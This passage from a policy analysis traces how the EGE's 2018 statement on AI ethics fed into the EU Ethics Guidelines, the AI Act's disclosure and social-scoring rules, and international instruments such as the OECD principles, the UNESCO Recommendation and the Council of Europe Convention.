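The EGE wanted a framework that the whole world would recognise, but it took its principles from European law. It wrote of "deeply entrenched European core values" (p. 10) and "European moral ideals" (p. 20). A government outside Europe might reasonably ask why it should adopt these principles.

The usual reply is that most of these values are not especially European. Smuha argues that human rights are among the most viable candidates for a universal morality, and that basing the Ethics Guidelines on them made the document more acceptable abroad. Many countries in different regions recognise the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and its two accompanying United Nations covenants, though she concedes that they do not enforce these rights equally. The Charter states that it reaffirms rights that come partly from the member states' international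 obligations.

The European Group on Ethics appealed to human rights in general terms and cited no United Nations human rights instrument as a source for its principles. If it had traced dignity or privacy to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as well as the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, it could have kept much the same list and made it easier to defend outside Europe.

In *Europe won't dictate the terms on Global AI*, published by NorvanReports in Ghana in June 2023, the analyst Bright Simons predicted "distinct efforts to dilute the EU's moral influence" on AI ethics and regulation. He did not object to the values. He thought the GDPR had spread because people in many countries already agreed that privacy was desirable, and hardly anyone had argued for weak protection. Because AI promises large benefits and its course is very uncertain, he expected governments to hesitate before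 copying Europe. Human rights law does little to meet this objection, because a government can accept every right on the list and still find European rules too burdensome.

Events in Southeast Asia soon gave some support to his prediction. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023) described a confidential draft of an AI guide by the ten-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as business-friendly and a setback for the EU's push for harmonised rules. The members agreed to the guide early in 2024. According to DW's *AI regulations*, the EU had sent officials to a dozen Asian countries the previous summer to win support for its stricter approach. LSE's *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation* (2024) notes that the guide emphasises regional cultural diversity and describes ASEAN as taking no side among the major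 powers.

The evidence from Africa is more mixed. *AI Ethics Shopping and Governance and Shrinking in Africa* finds that regional approaches there tend to follow the EU's. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* reports that the African Union's strategy includes human rights but also respect for African contexts, cultures and values. ECDPM recommends that African countries adapt EU rules selectively. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, is much more hostile. It calls mandatory EU-style digital rules "regulatory imperialism" for many poorer countries, because they raise compliance costs and make it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones.

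Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, object to how rules are imposed, not to Western values themselves. They argue that the harm comes when powerful states export rules to countries that had no part in writing them, and they compare this to colonial powers imposing their culture. They still want a global consensus anchored in international human rights norms, because they expect that without one, the powerful states will set the terms anyway.

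Their argument shows a tension among the EGE's requests. The first two would bring people with different values, and initiatives from around the world, into a common debate. The third would put the EU in charge of that debate, and the EGE had already based the opening list of principles on EU law.

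## What Europe and other international bodies built

The European Commission responded on the day the statement came out. Its press release of 9 March, *Commission kicks off work on marrying cutting-edge technology and ethical standards* (2018), opened applications for an expert group on AI, which was to draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year, "building on today's statement". The Commission also invited applications that day for a second group, on liability and new technologies.

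The Commission must have prepared this before the EGE published anything, and its staff had helped with the statement. The two bodies evidently wanted much the same thing in March 2018, but the press release is weak evidence that the EGE persuaded the Commission. Later documents are more useful because they show how people used the text.

### From the statement to the Ethics Guidelines

*Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the European Commission's AI strategy of 25 April, promised that stakeholders would develop the guidelines in cooperation with the EGE, building on its work. In its call for applications, the Commission planned a group of up to 30 members, but it later appointed 52. Under the call, the group's work would not bind the Commission to any follow-up.

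When the High-Level Expert Group first met in June 2018, a representative of the EGE presented the statement. According to Smuha, who coordinated the group, the statement was its first theoretical input, and the members kept building on it. A member of the EGE also attended the expert group's meetings, according to the European Commission's *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a record of a discussion with churches and humanist organisations that January.

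The expert group had a more practical job than the EGE because it had to tell developers what to do about "human autonomy" or "transparency" when building a system. It published a draft on 18 December 2018 and received comments from more than 500 people and organisations in six weeks. Some of the comments were irreconcilable. Readers disagreed about whether the text was too gloomy or too cheerful, and about whether it should discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning machines able to learn any intellectual task a human can. The group's members argued about that last point until the last hour of their final meeting.

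The Ethics Guidelines of 8 April 2019 set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The group derived seven requirements from these principles. People must stay in charge of AI systems. The systems must be safe and reliable, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent enough for others to trace and explain their decisions, treat people fairly, and benefit society and the environment. Somebody must also be accountable for the results.

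A list of questions helps organisations check their own systems against each requirement. Unlike the EGE's statement, the document has a heading for transparency and none for dignity or democracy, though it still starts from fundamental rights.

The best evidence of the EGE's influence is the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), issued on the same day as the guidelines. It states that the guidelines build "in particular" on the work of the EGE and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The Commission supported the seven requirements and encouraged companies to apply them, but noted that the guidelines created no new legal obligations.

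### Woopen's letter

Relations between the two groups had not been entirely smooth. On 5 February 2019 the Commission published a letter from Christiane Woopen, who chaired the EGE, to Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Research Professional News quoted her as writing that the EGE had "serious concerns" about the approach, societal vision and ethical reasoning behind the early work on AI ethics for the Commission. She warned of an approach that "appears to assume technological mastery to be an end in itself" and in which ethical values counted only as long as they did not get in the way.

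The December draft only partly fits that description. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) used "technological mastery" to mean competence, without which even well-meaning developers can cause harm. The draft also described AI as a means to well-being and "not an end in itself". But the group assumed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks "on the whole", and it wanted a climate "most favourable" to innovation and uptake. A reader could fairly conclude that the group had decided to proceed with AI before it considered the ethics.

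The draft guidelines defined trustworthy AI by two components, ethical purpose and technical robustness. The final version has three, because it separates obeying the law from being ethical. Ó Fathaigh (2019) reports in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that the final version asks for robustness "both from a technical and social perspective". That sentence no longer mentions technological mastery. The group also dropped beneficence, the duty to do good, from its principles.

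The expert group met three more times after the Commission published Woopen's letter, so the letter may have contributed to the change of wording, but no document shows that it caused any particular change. Smuha traces the split between law and ethics to complaints in the public consultation, after which the group set up a small legal task force to go through the text. She never mentions the letter in her detailed account of the revisions. By then the members also had comments from national governments to deal with.

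Industry pressure may explain other changes, which the EGE would not have liked. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the task of identifying uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included scoring citizens and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and the final text uses "concerns" instead. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their lobby groups, and four were experts in ethics.

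Smuha disputes that one camp dictated the result. The group worked by consensus, nobody filed a dissenting opinion, and on the most controversial points members often did not divide along interest lines. Consensus stops a faction from imposing its own text, but it also lets a faction block someone else's, and a list of prohibitions is easy to block. Both accounts could therefore be accurate.

Klöver and Fanta also report that the expert group, which had to recommend policy as well as write the ethics guidelines, suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. It still delivered its policy recommendations in June 2019, so at this stage the ethics work delayed the law by some months at most.

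### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

The right to know whether one is dealing with a machine became law more easily than anything else the EGE asked for. The Commission repeated the idea in its strategy within seven weeks of the EGE's call. The Ethics Guidelines put it under transparency, and the expert group raised the possibility of regulating it in its June 2019 policy recommendations.

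Article 50(1) of the AI Act now requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

Article 50(1) covers most of what the EGE wanted on disclosure, but it does not let people reserve certain tasks for humans, which the group also wanted. A caller must be able to find out that the voice on the line is synthetic, but has no right under this article to speak to a person instead.

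The European Parliament had asked for robots to be identifiable as robots a year before the EGE's statement, and no document shows that the rule in Article 50 came from the statement.

### Social scoring

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) raised social scoring on page 9 of the statement, outside the nine principles. Some countries were experimenting with systems that score people in order to "optimise" society, and the EGE compared these to caste systems. It argued that scoring turns people with different properties, such as a record of paying bills late, into different kinds of people. The group asked how to prevent such systems from becoming a basis for dominance, but it did not propose a ban.

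The Ethics Guidelines were milder than the EGE on citizen scoring. According to Legal Futures' summary of the final wording, the experts listed "citizen scoring in violation of fundamental rights" among their concerns and wanted any such system to be transparent and fair, with ways to challenge and correct a discriminatory score. That would permit a well-run scoring system, whereas the EGE objects to any system that sorts people into castes, however well it is run.

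The AI Act went further than the guidelines. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(c) has prohibited AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to detrimental treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban covers companies as well as public authorities.

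A lender that uses repayment history to decide on a loan can therefore stay within the law, while a city that used the same history to allocate school places probably could not. The Act bans certain consequences of scoring but still largely allows people to be sorted into kinds, so it does not answer the EGE's deeper objection. Still, a ban backed by fines is much closer to the EGE's position than the earlier "concern" was.

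The link between the statement and the Act as a whole is indirect but documented. The Commission recorded that the Ethics Guidelines built on the EGE's work, and recital 27 of the Act refers to the guidelines and their seven requirements. This is evidence that the statement influenced the Act generally, but not that it influenced the wording of either article.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

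The EU's rules on disclosure and social scoring make its record look better than it is, because both now apply. The EGE also demanded strict testing before release, early detection of biased data, and the ability to intervene in a system. The AI Act's closest equivalents are its duties for high-risk systems on risk management (Article 9), data quality (Article 10) and human oversight (Article 14).

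Those duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The first of the new dates is nearly ten years after the statement.

The EGE treated military and civilian systems as one subject, but Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

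The EU has also only partly answered the liability question. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes it easier for victims to prove a defect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025 with no agreement expected. Someone harmed by an AI system that isn't defective must still rely mostly on national law.

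### Beyond the EU

At the meeting with churches and humanists in January 2019, a participant asked about work at the United Nations and was told that a UN approach would be ideal, but consensus might be difficult, so engaging with interested countries might be more pragmatic. In April the Commission adopted roughly this plan, naming Japan, Canada and Singapore as possible first partners. This was a sensible way to get something done, but narrower than the inclusive global debate the EGE had in mind.

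The first result came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which adopted its AI principles in May 2019. They closely resemble the Ethics Guidelines. Smuha explains that the Commission and several members of the expert group also sat on the OECD's group, and that the OECD took over the term "trustworthy AI". Forty-two countries signed up at first. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, supported principles drawn from the OECD's. Smuha found the OECD text relatively abstract, with little on what following it requires in practice, which may partly explain why so many governments could accept it.

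UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, got wider agreement when all 193 of its member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation says AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance at all, which is a firmer position on scoring than the Ethics Guidelines took. It is voluntary, however, and the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was not a UNESCO member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and has given notice to leave again at the end of December 2026.

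The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the nearest thing to the international legal framework in the EGE's closing sentence. Ó Fathaigh notes that its foreign ministers agreed in May 2019 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Five years later, the Council adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which countries outside Europe can also join.

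The Convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it once it is in force, but it has large gaps. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state can choose how to address the risks from other private companies. Its disclosure rule, in Article 15, is weaker than the AI Act's. States "shall seek to ensure" that people know they are interacting with AI, as appropriate for the context.

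Ten parties, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, signed the Convention on the day it opened, 5 September 2024. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. The Convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, and a further wait of at least three months. It had not entered into force by the end of 2025. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office keeps the current count of ratifications.

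The United Nations started last. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 members. It scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and others, and its output is a summary written by the co-chairs.

| Instrument | Membership | Binding? | Main exemptions | Status |
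|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | 42 countries at first; 47 adherents, including the EU, by 2024 | No | None needed, as adherence is voluntary | In use; revised in May 2024 |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | 193 states at adoption | No | None needed, as adherence is voluntary | In use; the United States is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026 |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | Ten signatories on the first day, more since | Yes, for parties, once in force | Defence; national security; much latitude on private companies | Open for signature; not in force at the end of 2025 |
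| UN Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | No | Military uses | First session scheduled for July 2026, second for 2027 |

Several of these texts express the same concerns as the EGE, and people who had worked on the Ethics Guidelines carried some of its ideas to the OECD. This doesn't show that the statement itself shaped any of the four texts, because by 2019 the same ideas were in dozens of documents and diplomats could have found them elsewhere.

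### The requests, one by one

The table takes the EGE's six requests in their original order and adds the overall call for a framework.

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wide public debate on ethics and values | Partly met | The Commission ran an open consultation and an online forum with over 3,500 members by mid-2019, but those who took part had selected themselves |
| Platform joining up the global initiatives | Partly met | The UN Dialogue brings governments together; it has no mandate to merge the codes of companies and professional bodies |
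| EU at the vanguard, with the Commission launching the process | Met | The Commission began on the day of the statement, and the EU went on to pass a binding law |
| Ethical guidelines as a basis for standards and legislation | Met | The expert group published them in April 2019, and the AI Act cites them |
| Review of existing law and the need for new instruments | Met | The Commission reviewed safety and liability rules, then proposed the AI Act |
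| Clear liability for damage | Partly met | The EU updated product liability but dropped the directive on fault-based claims; there is no international rule |
| Common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework | Partly met | Most governments have endorsed ethical principles; the one treaty has far fewer signatories and wide exemptions |
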